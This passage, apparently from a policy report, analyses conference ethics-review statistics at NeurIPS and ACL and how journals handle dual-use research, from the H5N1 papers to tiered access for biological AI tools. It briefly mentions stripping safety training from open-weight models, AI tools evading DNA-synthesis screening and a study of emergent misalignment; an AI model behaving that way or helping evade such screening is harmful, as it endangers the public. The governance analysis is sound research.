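The NeurIPS figures for 2021 come from Bengio and colleagues, those for 2022 and 2023 from a report by the ethics chairs (NeurIPS, 2023), and those for 2024 from a conference fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2024). Most of the ACL figures come from ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, a table where each conference's ethics chairs enter their own numbers to help their successors estimate the workload. The submission totals for two ACL conferences come from NAACL (2021) and ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025). ACL-IJCNLP 2021 was that year's main ACL conference, and EACL is the European chapter's conference. A dash marks a missing or unusable figure.

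| Conference | Submitted | Flagged | Share flagged | Given an ethics review | Conditional acceptances | Rejections on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 250 | 8 | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | – | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | – | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | – | – | – |
| NAACL 2021 | 1,967 | 156 | 7.9% | 113 | 15 | 4 |
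| ACL-IJCNLP 2021 | – | 247 | – | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | – | 150 | – | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| ACL 2024 | – | 391 | – | 56 | – | 4 |
| EMNLP 2024 | – | 369 | – | 73 | 47 | – |
| ACL 2025 | over 8,300 | 262 | about 3% | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | – | 98 | – | 49 | 0 | 0 |

In the ACL rows, several figures in the last two columns are counts of recommendations by ethics chairs, which the conference organizers did not always follow.

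NeurIPS appears to have stopped publishing the number of flags. The 2025 fact sheet, NeurIPS (2025), lists 641 ethics reviewers and 21,575 submissions but not the number of flags. Two long NeurIPS accounts of that year's reviewing also omit it: *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) and *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). There does not seem to be a count for 2026 either.

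The yearly NeurIPS rates are not quite comparable because from 2022 on they include the datasets and benchmarks track, which is for papers that present new data or tests. Reviewers flag papers in that track much more often. In 2023 they flagged 11% of them, compared with 3.2% in the main track. The main-track rate was fairly steady over the first three years, at 2.9%, 3.5% and 3.2%.

The jump in 2024 is harder to explain, because growth in the datasets track accounts for only part of it. That track nearly doubled in size that year, which would have raised the overall rate even if reviewers had behaved as before. At each track's 2023 rate, the two tracks together would have produced about 700 flags, but NeurIPS counted 958.

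The ethics chairs of 2023 had been encouraged by the fall from 4.4% to 3.8%, which they took as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. A change to the form is at least as good an explanation. In 2022, reviewers could flag a paper without naming an area of concern, and for 80 of the 362 main-track papers they named none. From 2023 they had to pick at least one. Without those 80 papers the main-track rate for 2022 was 2.7%, so flags with a stated area became more common in 2023. (Some of the reviewers who would have left the question blank presumably now ticked a box, so this comparison isn't clean either.)

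NeurIPS has given two different counts of the papers flagged in 2022. Its report that autumn counted 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, or 500 in all. A year later, the new ethics chairs gave 362 and 112, or 474. The datasets counts differ by 31, which is also the number of datasets papers with a confirmed ethical issue, so somebody may have counted those papers twice. The match could be a coincidence, and double counting them would not explain the main-track gap. Using the earlier count instead of the later one raises the overall rate only from 4.4% to 4.6%, but lowers the datasets rate from 25% to 18%.

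NeurIPS had 396 volunteer ethics reviewers for 502 flagged papers in 2023, and 377 for 958 in 2024. At two reviews per paper, the standard in 2021, each reviewer in 2024 would have had to write about five, the most NeurIPS asks of anyone. In 2025 it had 641 reviewers, enough to cover about 1,600 papers at the same rate, so the organisers probably expected the number of flags to keep rising.

### Outcomes at NeurIPS

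NeurIPS's fullest published account of outcomes covers 2021. Of the papers that reviewers flagged, 202 received two ethics reviews and 48 received one. The chairs conditionally accepted eight papers, pending specific changes, and all eight were eventually accepted. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because they thought its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final-version deadline. Ethical concerns therefore formally affected the decisions on nine papers, about 3% of those flagged and 0.1% of submissions.

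ICLR had a similar result in 2023, with five conditional acceptances among 190 flagged papers.

By the reasoning behind that one rejection, a group with a hazardous model would probably have received a conditional acceptance, because it could add an access form for the model's weights in a few days, while collecting new data can take months.

Flagged papers did worse than others at NeurIPS 2021. The conference accepted 16% of them, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29%, compared with 20%. The flags may not have caused the difference, since some reviewers had flagged papers they disliked. The acceptance rate implies that the conference accepted about 42 flagged papers, roughly 34 of them without a formal ethical condition. Their authors may have made changes anyway.

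The datasets track joined the ethics process late that year. Reviewers flagged ten of its papers, and the track rejected one partly for ethical reasons.

For 2022, NeurIPS reported outcomes mainly for the datasets track. Of the 81 papers in the original count, 50 had no apparent ethical issue and 31 had a confirmed one. The ethics chairs classed two of these issues as minor and 25 as serious. They considered the other four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, with a written justification. The track chairs made the final decisions, which NeurIPS did not report.

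The issues in that track included consent, privacy, biometric data and data storage. So ethics reviewers sometimes ask how authors store files, at least when the files are datasets about people. Reviewers often recommended better documentation.

In the NeurIPS 2022 main track, reviewers flagged 115 papers without naming an area of concern. The ethics chairs had to read each one to work out what the concern might be, and found no apparent issue in 103. They did not say how many of the other 304 flagged papers had a real problem or what happened to them. NeurIPS has published no outcomes for 2023 or later, so the best evidence on what its ethics reviews achieve predates ChatGPT.

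ICLR also described how it sorted its flagged papers in 2023. The program chairs sent papers on models with potential ethical biases, including pretrained and generative models, to the ethics committee only if the system had been deployed or posed immediate harm. This rule was about bias, and applying it to hazardous models would be risky because authors who upload a checkpoint have not deployed anything in the usual sense, and any harm would come later and be caused by someone else.

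### Outcomes at the ACL conferences

ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) follow flagged papers further than any other account. Reviewers and chairs flagged 391 papers for ACL 2024, and the ethics chairs decided that 75 needed a full ethics review. For about ten others, they sent the authors comments on minor issues. Around 20 papers dropped out because their authors withdrew them or the organisers rejected them without review. Each remaining paper went to one ethics reviewer and one chair, and 56 received a verdict.

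Many of the authors never committed their papers to ACL 2024 after seeing the reviews.

| Verdict of the ethics committee | Papers | Committed to ACL 2024 | Rejected | Accepted to Findings | Accepted to the main conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend rejection | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Major issues | 26 or 27 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Minor issues | 24 | 19 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

(The chairs give the number with major issues as 27 in one place and 26 in another. The remaining paper had no issue.)

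ACL accepted three of the seven committed papers with major issues, based on the authors' replies and the senior area chairs' recommendations. The ethics chairs repeated their concerns in the feedback to the authors. The program chairs checked that accepted papers reflected the ethics reviews, for instance in their discussion sections. Checking the text can confirm that authors discussed a risk, but not that they changed how they distribute a model.

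About 19 papers with major issues never reached a decision at ACL 2024. Their authors may have revised them, sent them to another conference or given up. Authors committed 79% of the papers with minor issues to the conference, but only about a quarter of those with major ones. The ethics reviews may have caused this difference, but authors also hold back papers with poor technical reviews, and the chairs do not compare the scores of the two groups. If one of the 19 came with a hazardous model, neither the ethics committee nor ACL had any further say over it.

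The chairs named attacks on language models as one of three prominent themes that year, along with the building of text collections and the use of language models for unsuitable purposes. They advised people who study such attacks to follow the norms of security research:

- disclose the intent of the research;
- get legal advice before starting;
- take active steps to protect data;
- tell the companies whose products have the flaws before publishing, and give them a chance to make repairs.

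They added that publication can go ahead "even if the vulnerabilities are remediated", where they presumably meant "are not remediated".

Like coordinated disclosure in general, the chairs' recommendations help with a chatbot that a company can repair, but much less with a modified model. A group that removes the safety training from an open-weight model could follow all of them by writing to the developer three months before uploading the result, and the chairs gave no advice on whether to upload it.

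The ethics committee for ACL-IJCNLP 2021 received about 247 papers, 50 of them by mistake, according to ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021). About 115 of the rest raised only common issues, and for these the chairs wrote standard review texts on dual use, pay for crowd workers, data privacy and copyright. The chairs do not say how many authors received the text on dual use.

Standard texts were reasonable for a small committee with little time, and a paragraph on dual use might be enough for a new method of summarising news. But when a paper releases a hazardous model, someone has to read the release plan. The chairs reserved two reviewers for papers with more complex issues, so a paper got that attention only if the chairs classified it as complex.

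Final decisions also tend to be milder than the ethics chairs' recommendations. Of the 30 flagged papers that still had a chance of acceptance at NAACL 2021, the ethics chairs found 11 acceptable as they were, and recommended conditional acceptance for 15 and rejection for four. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports seven conditional acceptances, though some of the other papers may have been rejected on technical grounds, and the seven may cover only the main track. Most of the conditions were requests for clarification, for example about research on human subjects.

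EMNLP 2022 accepted 15 papers conditionally and another 29 with specific ethics comments. Nobody checked whether those 29 papers' authors had acted on the comments. If ethics reviewers asked them to restrict access to a model, they could have ignored the request without consequences.

The small number of ethical rejections leaves out some cases. The table records zero for ACL-IJCNLP 2021, but the ethics committee recommended rejecting two papers that then failed on technical grounds before the process ended. An area chair at the same conference also rejected a paper for ethical reasons during ordinary reviewing. The ethics chairs let that decision stand because they did not want to suggest that only their committee could reject a paper on ethical grounds. Other conferences have probably had similar uncounted cases.

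Several entries in the ACL table need care:

- For EMNLP 2021, which the table above leaves out, ACL lists 280 flagged papers, 76 reviewed and 145 conditionally accepted. The last two numbers may have been swapped, since a conference could hardly impose ethical conditions on more papers than it reviewed.
- For EMNLP 2023, also left out, ACL lists two rejections, but the chairs remark that no paper was rejected for ethical reasons in the end. The two are probably recommendations.
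- For ACL 2024, ACL lists 51 conditional acceptances. That is the number of papers with minor or major issues, and the conference rejected some of them.
- For EACL 2026, the ethics chair was not sure of the outcome. She learned that there had been no conditional acceptances only when she met the program chairs, after authors had received their decisions.

The ACL 2025 figures look better but are incomplete. Ethics reviewers assessed 154 papers and found no real issue in 24 and minor issues in 68. Another 36 are listed as conditional acceptances and ten as rejections, which leaves 16 unaccounted for. Ten is the highest number of rejections in the ACL table, but as at ACL 2024, these may be recommendations rather than final decisions. ACL does not say what the papers were about.

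These figures depend heavily on how papers are filtered before ethics review. At EMNLP 2020, the organisers called in ethics chairs only after reviewing had finished. The chairs received 15 papers, of which eight were conditionally accepted and six were rejected. These were presumably the hardest cases, so the high share of rejections does not mean that the committee was stricter than later ones.

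### How many flags could concern hazardous models?

No conference has published a count of flags for hazardous models, so an estimate has to start from the most closely related categories. NeurIPS broke down its main-track flags by area from 2021 to 2023. The percentages below are shares of all main-track submissions.

| Area of concern | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate potential applications and impact | 52 (0.6%) | 47 (0.5%) | 76 (0.6%) |
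| Failure to comply with the Code of Ethics | – | – | 53 (0.4%) |
| Privacy and security | 51 (0.6%) | 63 (0.6%) | 91 (0.7%) |

NeurIPS also published shares of flagged papers for 2023, but these appear to be wrong because they were calculated using the number of papers flagged in 2022 (362) instead of 2023 (395). For example, NeurIPS gives the 76 papers in the first row as 21.0% of the total, when the correct share is 19.2%. All the 2023 shares are too high by the same proportion. As a result, NeurIPS reported that flags for discrimination and bias had nearly tripled as a share of flagged papers, when the correct increase is about 2.4 times. The counts seem correct.

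The first two rows are the most relevant. A reviewer worried that a model could help someone make a toxin would most likely have ticked "inappropriate potential applications". A reviewer who thought the authors had released a high-risk model without safeguards could have ticked the box for the Code.

Adding the rows together would count some papers twice, because reviewers ticked 588 areas for the 395 papers, or about one and a half per paper. The two rows cover 76 papers if every paper flagged under the Code was also flagged for its applications, and 129 if there was no overlap. Between 0.6% and 1.0% of main-track submissions were therefore flagged in at least one of the two areas.

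Most of those papers were probably not about hazardous models. Bengio and colleagues listed common ethical issues in the 2021 submissions, including fake faces and voices, misinformation, biometric surveillance and police profiling. Their closest example to a hazardous model was research on attacks against publicly deployed systems, whose authors had not properly warned the organisations involved before publication. They gave no examples from biology or weapons research.

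If one in ten of the 76 papers concerned a hazardous model, there were about eight such papers in 2023. At the same rates, there would have been about 13 in the larger main track of 2025. The one-in-ten share is a guess, and the true number could be zero in some years. A handful to a few dozen such flags a year at NeurIPS seems plausible, but several hundred does not.

The two categories do not give a firm upper limit either, because reviewers might have put relevant papers elsewhere. An offensive security agent, for example, could be under "privacy and security". Adding that area to the two categories gives 220 papers, or 1.8% of main-track submissions, if no paper was flagged in more than one area. Other relevant papers could be under "responsible research practice" or among the 107 flagged papers in the datasets track, for which NeurIPS gave no breakdown.

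Committees also miss some papers that should be flagged. In 2021, when one committee flagged a paper, a second committee reviewing it usually did not. In 2022, the ethics chairs repeated the previous year's keyword search for overlooked papers. The keywords came from topics that had caused problems before, such as surveillance and facial recognition, so the search would probably have missed the first paper to release a model that designs toxins.

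All of these categories are also at least three years old. Reviewers in 2023 had seen far fewer capable open-weight models than reviewers have now, and overall flags at NeurIPS nearly doubled the following year. A count of how often reviewers in 2026 ticked the separate safety and security box would be much closer to the number in question, and NeurIPS could publish it without identifying any papers.

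### Ethics reviews that outsiders can read

A more direct approach would be to count the ethics reviews that discuss releasing a model. This is mostly impossible at NeurIPS, which keeps ethics reviews confidential unless an accepted paper's authors publish them. NeurIPS (2024) explained in its call for ethics reviewers that the rule was meant to "minimize exposure risks".

The public reviews are therefore a skewed sample. Authors have more reason to publish a review that clears them than one that accuses them of endangering the public. Papers that NeurIPS rejected on ethical grounds, which would be the most informative, are excluded by design. Some reviews of the four severe cases in the 2022 datasets track may be public, since some authors in that group left their discussions open, but NeurIPS did not name the papers.

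Public ethics reviews that discuss the release of a model's weights are hard to find. The clearest text on the subject is a sample review from ACL Rolling Review (ARR), in which the reviewer asks the authors to promise not to release their model. The sample is meant for training reviewers, so it shows what ARR considers an acceptable recommendation, but not how often reviewers make one.

ICLR would be a better place to look because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Nishi and colleagues have already found 2,498 flagged ICLR submissions, though they examined what authors had changed in only 446 papers that were resubmitted after a rejection or withdrawal. Somebody could search the reviews of all the flagged submissions for words like "weights", "checkpoint" and "release", then read the results. A few people could probably do this in a week or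 two. The search would give the first real count of how often reviewers at a large machine-learning conference object to the release of a dangerous model, though it would miss papers that nobody flagged.

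## How journals handle dual-use papers

Life-science journals began writing rules for dangerous papers in 2003, well before machine-learning conferences did. An editor worried about a manuscript can consult experts, ask for changes over several months, or refuse to publish, though refusals on security grounds are very rare. Editors developed the rules for research on viruses, bacteria and toxins, where a malicious reader would mostly want information in the text. A malicious reader of a paper about a hazardous model would mostly want the weights, which authors usually distribute through a site the journal does not run.

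### The editors' statement of 2003

In autumn 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Scientists and politicians began to ask whether journals might be helping terrorists. Some authors asked the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), a large journal publisher, to let them leave critical details out of their papers. ASM feared that nobody could then check the results, and urged the US National Academy of Sciences to bring editors, scientists and security experts together.

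The Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) came out of a meeting in Washington that January. Its 32 signatories included the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Nearly all the participants believed that some information is too dangerous to publish, although they could not define it. They wrote that if an editor concludes that a paper would do more harm than good, the authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it.

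The signatories also promised to keep publishing papers in enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the results, partly because research on defences against biological attack depends on it. The two promises conflict when the dangerous part of a paper is also the part a reader needs to repeat the work. The editors did not resolve this conflict and left each journal to design its own procedure. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics has a similar conflict between controlled release and access for outside auditors.

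A committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven kinds of experiment that deserved extra scrutiny. All seven concern pathogens, toxins, or the vaccines, drugs and tests used against them. Daniel Salsbury, managing editor of PNAS, lists them in "Editors Must Be Aware of Dual-Use Research" (*Science Editor*, 2011).

On the committee's advice, the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In 2007 the board introduced a narrower term, dual-use research of concern (DURC). The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) defines DURC as research likely to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten things such as public health, agriculture or the environment. A trained model is arguably a product or a technology, so the definition could cover one, even though the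 board was thinking mainly of laboratory experiments.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Both groups had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between mammals. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the journals' editors recognised that someone could misuse the results and asked the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether to publish them.

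In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the authors to remove the details needed to repeat the experiments, and it wanted somebody to provide those details to researchers with a legitimate need, as in a gated model release.

*What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?* recounts that both scientists initially agreed. But one of the laboratories was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international, and *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* points out that no authority was both able and willing to decide who should receive the full papers.

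The US government had legal problems too. Under a 1985 directive, it restricts basic research only by classifying it, and these groups had done their work in open laboratories. An official archive of the missing passages might not have stayed confidential. The 2017 National Academies report explains that the public can request unclassified information held by a federal agency unless one of nine exemptions applies.

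In February 2012 a World Health Organization panel recommended full publication because the research could help countries prepare for a natural pandemic. When NSABB met again in March, it had revised versions of both papers and more information about the research, and it knew that the government could not force anyone to withhold the details. It voted for publication. Both papers appeared later that year, Fouchier's only after he obtained a Dutch export licence.

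Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, one of NSABB's first members, said at the 2025 National Academies workshop on computational biology that the journals, the authors and the US National Institutes of Health had not followed the board's first recommendation. He was right about the outcome, but the journals did hold the papers for months, and the board changed its advice. The delay was useful because few people other than the authors, reviewers and officials had the details yet. Biologists seldom posted preprints then, and bioRxiv, now their main preprint server, opened only in 2013.

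Withholding has worked in a smaller case. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a new type of botulinum toxin after their authors agreed to leave out its genetic sequence. This may be a better precedent for models than H5N1, because the sequence is a separate piece of data. Readers can follow the papers without it, just as they can follow a paper about a model without the weights. For H5N1, the board wanted to remove part of the explanation of the method.

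### Screening at the American Society for Microbiology

ASM created a Responsible Publications Committee after the H5N1 dispute. It publishes 16 journals, and the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Responds to NSABB Draft Policy Recommendations* (2022) sets out how they look for dangerous manuscripts:

1. Software searches every manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names on the US government's list of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.
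2. People at the journal also check it by hand, using a set of questions about dual use.
3. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief reads the manuscript.
4. The editor-in-chief can pass it to the committee, whose members include current and former members of NSABB.

Salsbury reported in 2011 that referees could also warn the editor by ticking a box on ASM's review form.

ASM's procedure is more systematic than most conference procedures, in which a paper usually gets an ethics review only if one of its few reviewers notices a problem. ASM's committee also has the right expertise for a paper about a virus. For a paper about a model, ASM's keyword list has the same weakness as a conference's keyword search, because the paper may never name the danger. The committee's microbiologists might also need help judging what the model can do.

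The outcomes are less clear than the steps. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) found that ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual use, though it had published some with an accompanying editorial. Imperiale told the 2025 workshop that ASM had not rejected any papers over biosafety or biosecurity concerns, but had asked authors for changes.

The two accounts agree on rejections. They are also compatible on changes if the changes did not involve removing information. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* describes journals handling controversial virus papers this way. The journals almost always published in full and often added an editorial on the scientific value of the work. They also usually asked the authors to say more about their safety and security measures, which made the paper longer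 without removing the dangerous information.

Neither account gives the number of manuscripts that ASM flagged, discussed or changed, so outsiders cannot tell how many difficult papers the committee sees each year.

### Refusals elsewhere

Other journals very rarely refuse papers on security grounds. Nightingale (2015), in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, mentions a study of 127 editors-in-chief, none of whom had refused a manuscript on biosecurity grounds alone. But at an international meeting in 2008, one editor said her journal had rejected two. In one case, the author would not make the changes she wanted, and another journal later published the paper.

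The most famous disputes all ended in publication. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, work on H5N1 and another bird flu virus, and the synthesis of horsepox virus. In each case, the editors, a journal's committee or an outside body such as NSABB supported publication.

This record may mean that the procedures are a formality, or that very few papers are dangerous enough to refuse, because universities and funders have already stopped the worst projects or because sensible authors leave out the worst details. Some dangerous manuscripts must also be rejected on scientific grounds, and nobody counts those as security rejections. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is right, but they do make it unrealistic to expect an editor to refuse a good paper because of its model, particularly when the authors can go to another journal.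 Imperiale raised that worry at the workshop and suggested that better training would make researchers less inclined to try other journals after a refusal.

Many journals have had no procedure for handling dual-use papers. *One Study, Two Paths* reports a survey by the bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues of 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual use, and 9 (5.8%) had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term, and another seemed to think that "dual use" meant two methods of peer review. The survey is about fifteen years old, but *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, reported that most journals still had no written policy.

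### Who declares a risk, and what editors can do about it

The table compares three procedures. The entry for *Science* and PNAS comes from Salsbury's 2011 article and may omit any requirements the journals have added since.

| Publisher | Who raises the concern | Whom the editors consult | What the editors can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Authors, where regulations apply, or editors | Outside experts, who may review the dual-use risk separately | Decline the paper, or correct, retract or remove it after publication |
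| *Science* and PNAS (2011) | Authors | Security experts, if needed | Publish unchanged, edit, add a commentary or reject (options drawn from several journals' policies) |
| ASM | Software, staff or referees | The editor-in-chief, then possibly the committee | Ask for changes or publish an editorial; has never rejected a paper on these grounds |

Springer Nature's *Dual Use Research of Concern* applies to manuscripts with information that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. The benefits of publishing such a manuscript must outweigh the risks. Springer Nature expects this test to stop an otherwise acceptable paper "only very rarely", because openness also helps society notice threats and defend against them.

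Springer Nature's policy covers nuclear and chemical threats as well as biological ones and leaves the list open, so a hazardous model of any kind could come under it. But the policy does not mention software, weights or file storage, and authors have only a narrow duty to disclose. Where regulations on dual-use research exist, authors must say whether their study is subject to them and, if it is, name the authority that approved it and give a reference number. A group that trained a model on a university cluster may have no such authority to name. It can honestly leave this part out, and the editors then have to notice the danger themselves.

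Springer Nature has one sentence that comes close to a rule on storage. If a study reports material that can cause harm outside the laboratory, the manuscript should describe how the authors contain it. The example given is biosafety, so the sentence is clearly about microbes and similar materials. But a checkpoint of a hazardous model can also cause harm outside the laboratory, and an editor could reasonably use this sentence to ask who has access to the project folder. Any comparable items in the NeurIPS and ACL checklists apply only to data.

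The policies also differ in the options they give editors besides publishing or refusing a paper. Springer Nature names no such option before publication, though its editors can presumably ask for edits as on any other subject. Salsbury's list does include editing out harmful details. An example of the commentary option is a 2005 PNAS paper that used mathematics to model an attack on a food supply and appeared with an editorial. Its model was a set of equations printed in the article, so an editor could have removed the model by cutting them, but editing a paper can't remove a model with billions of weights on a hosting site.

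Editors in 2011 were reluctant to act outside their own journals. At the meeting Salsbury describes, many thought it unwise to tell an author's university about a dual-use concern unless they also suspected misconduct such as fabrication. They left open whether to warn another journal about a paper they had rejected, and almost all thought a single policy for every journal would be problematic.

In September 2025, WHO brought together publishers, editors and a preprint publisher. *Governance of dual-use research* summarises the discussion. Journals still usually relied on authors to declare a risk, experts to review it and editors to escalate hard cases. Participants said that journals define dual use differently, that many researchers are unaware of the issue, and that AI and the growing complexity of the science make risks harder to assess. They also saw a weakness in the other routes to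 publication.

This time the conclusions called for more consistent assessment across journals, more expertise in new fields, and better management of sensitive data and code. The last recommendation implies that a paper's text is no longer the only concern. Model weights fall somewhere between data and code, so publishers who follow this advice should mention them explicitly.

### Three AI papers

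Three recent papers show how journals handle dual-use AI research. In the first, Urbina and colleagues (2022) reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a Springer Nature journal, that drug-design software could also propose highly toxic chemicals. They wrote the article as a warning to their own field and published neither the chemicals nor the altered model.

Editing works well for a paper like this because readers can understand the warning without the dangerous material. But the case is a weak test of the journal. The software belonged to a drug-discovery company with commercial reasons to keep it private, so the editors did not have to persuade anyone not to upload a model. The article was also a comment, a short format that journals do not always send to referees.

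Companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests for dangerous sequences. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere tested whether AI protein-design tools could defeat this screening, and published the study in *Science* in 2025. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, report that the study team judged some of its data and tools to be dangerous because people could use them to get past the screening or probe it for weaknesses. Microsoft then announced a tiered access scheme for this material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), in which users have to meet stricter conditions to get riskier material.

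The initiative seems to have come from the researchers, because Carter and Butchello credit the risk assessment to the study team and the announcement to Microsoft and IBBIS, and do not describe the arrangement as a condition that *Science* imposed. *Science* still made a concession by publishing a paper when ordinary readers could not download all of its supporting material, since the journal's editor had signed the 2003 promise of reproducibility.

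IBBIS also fills a gap from 2012, when no organisation outside government was willing to help control access. However, the precedent may not cover a newly trained model, because Carter and Butchello describe the restricted material as data and tools. Microsoft also had money and partners, and its researchers evidently wanted the restrictions. An editor dealing with a university group that wants to publish everything would have a harder job.

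The third paper is the *Nature* study by Betley and colleagues, who call the spread of bad behaviour they observed "emergent misalignment". *Nature* releases the referees' reports for every research paper submitted since 16 June 2025. Betley and colleagues submitted theirs two months earlier, so they could choose whether to publish the reports. Those reports would be the natural place to look for a discussion of whether to release the models.

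Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models through OpenAI's online service, and OpenAI kept those weights, so the referees would have had only some of the models to discuss. Betley and colleagues did hold the fine-tuned weights of their 32-billion-parameter model, but it is not hazardous, so referees could have ignored its release without being careless. Springer Nature's policy concerns significant threats, and this model would probably not qualify as one.

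### Do rules for pathogens fit model weights?

Suppose the hypothetical biology group from the first section had kept its checkpoint off the internet and submitted to a journal. An editor would have several advantages over a NeurIPS area chair. The editor has no fixed decision date and can wait weeks for advice from a biosecurity specialist. The editor also knows who the authors are, and can look at their website and discuss with them what they have released. Most importantly, the authors want to be published and will often accept a reasonable condition in return.

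The remedies in journal policies apply to the paper, so their effect on a model that has not yet been released is mostly indirect.

| Remedy | Effect on a dangerous passage | Effect on unreleased weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for changes | The passage disappears from the published paper | None, unless the editor asks for changes to the release as well |
| Add an editorial | The passage stays, with a warning | None |
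| Withhold details from most readers | Works if somebody decides who receives them | Works in the same way, but each recipient gets a working model |
| Decline the paper | The passage stays out of this journal | The authors can upload the weights anyway |
| Retract or remove the paper later | The passage leaves the journal's site | None |

Participants in the 2025 workshop observed that journals can only accept or reject a manuscript, and that authors can publish a rejected one elsewhere. Valda Vinson of *Science* called journals the last step in the process and wanted risk assessment and access controls to come earlier. Imperiale said that publication is "way too late" to stop dangerous work, and that most of the people doing this kind of review do not know what the concerns are.

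Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press was more positive about the role of journals. He said they can and should be gatekeepers for information that should not spread widely, but he too wanted a system that identifies risks before submission.

These are good reasons for funders and universities to act first, but they don't justify leaving weights out of journal policies. Editors can already ask authors to describe how they contain a virus, so they need no new power to ask how authors store a checkpoint and to make a gated release a condition of acceptance. The workshop participants proposed manuscript checklists for responsible dissemination and gave the NeurIPS checklist as a reference. That checklist is a sensible starting point for the question of release, but it doesn't cover storage.

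Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington, offer the most detailed answer to the harder question of what an editor should ask for. They interviewed developers, funders and other experts, and propose four levels of risk for biological AI tools. Only tools at the lowest level would be completely open. Users of riskier tools would have to show that they are legitimate, with stricter checks at each level.

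An editor can usefully consider a model's code, training data and weights separately. The code alone may be enough for referees to judge whether a method is new. The weights and code together give a user all of the model's capabilities. The code and training data together let a skilled user build an equivalent model, given enough computing power. If a group trained its model in three weeks on a shared university cluster, then published the code and all the data but restricted the weights, another group with a similar cluster could have its own copy within a month. Restricting only the weights would achieve little in this case, although it would still stop people who lack the skill or the hardware.

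For riskier tools, Carter and Butchello favour access through an online interface. Users send requests to a model on the developer's computers but can't download it. The developer can then monitor use, keep safeguards in place and withdraw access. Because this is safer than a download, the developer can also admit more people. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the structure of proteins, this way, but provides the weights only to users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the code or weights, which DeepMind made available six months later.

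Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted at the workshop that tiered access can work for a biological design system. In his view, a person either has access or does not, and once anyone has it, the developer loses control of the model. He is right about downloads, but an online interface addresses much of his objection because users can run the model without being able to copy or alter it. Scientists who need to fine-tune the model or examine its weights would still have to apply for the file.

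Academic incentives also discourage restricted releases. A University of Virginia academic who worked on *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) sits on promotion committees. It took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software, and most would not see a restricted release as a comparable achievement. A university laboratory would also have to pay to keep the access service running. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, which would help with the cost but not with promotion. Journals could help with promotion, since these committees value publications most. If editors accepted well-managed restricted access as meeting their sharing rules, authors could limit access to a model and still publish in a good journal.

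*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* also describes a proposal for the stage before training. Writing in *Science*, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues (2026) propose sorting biological datasets into five levels by how much they could contribute to dangerous AI abilities, with tighter controls at each level. They would focus on new data about viruses, especially data that connect a virus's genes to how it spreads or causes disease. A group without such data could not train the most concerning models, so journal editors would have less to worry about. However, they acknowledge that these controls could slow down scientists who need to share data quickly during an outbreak.

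Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data, thought tiered access would be fairly easy to build and that the difficult part is deciding who is responsible for it. She did not want researchers to have that responsibility. Dryad's curators check every submission for sensitive data and send some authors to repositories with tighter controls, so a journal could work with a repository of that kind instead of deciding for itself who gets access. Imperiale noted that scientists already control access to data about human subjects, and thought a comparable system for dangerous research deserved more discussion.

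An online interface keeps the model's weights away from users, but it does not protect the laboratory's own copies. The laboratory also has to decide what happens when the grant runs out, since a journal archives a paper indefinitely but a university laboratory may be unable to pay for its server after a few years. If the editor accepted the paper on the understanding that access would stay restricted, the laboratory should have said by then who will take over the weights or delete them.

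## What review can change once the preprint and weights are public

Once a model's weights are public, reviewers and editors still control what appears in the paper. They can also influence the authors' download page, as long as the authors want something from them. They cannot remove copies that other people have saved.

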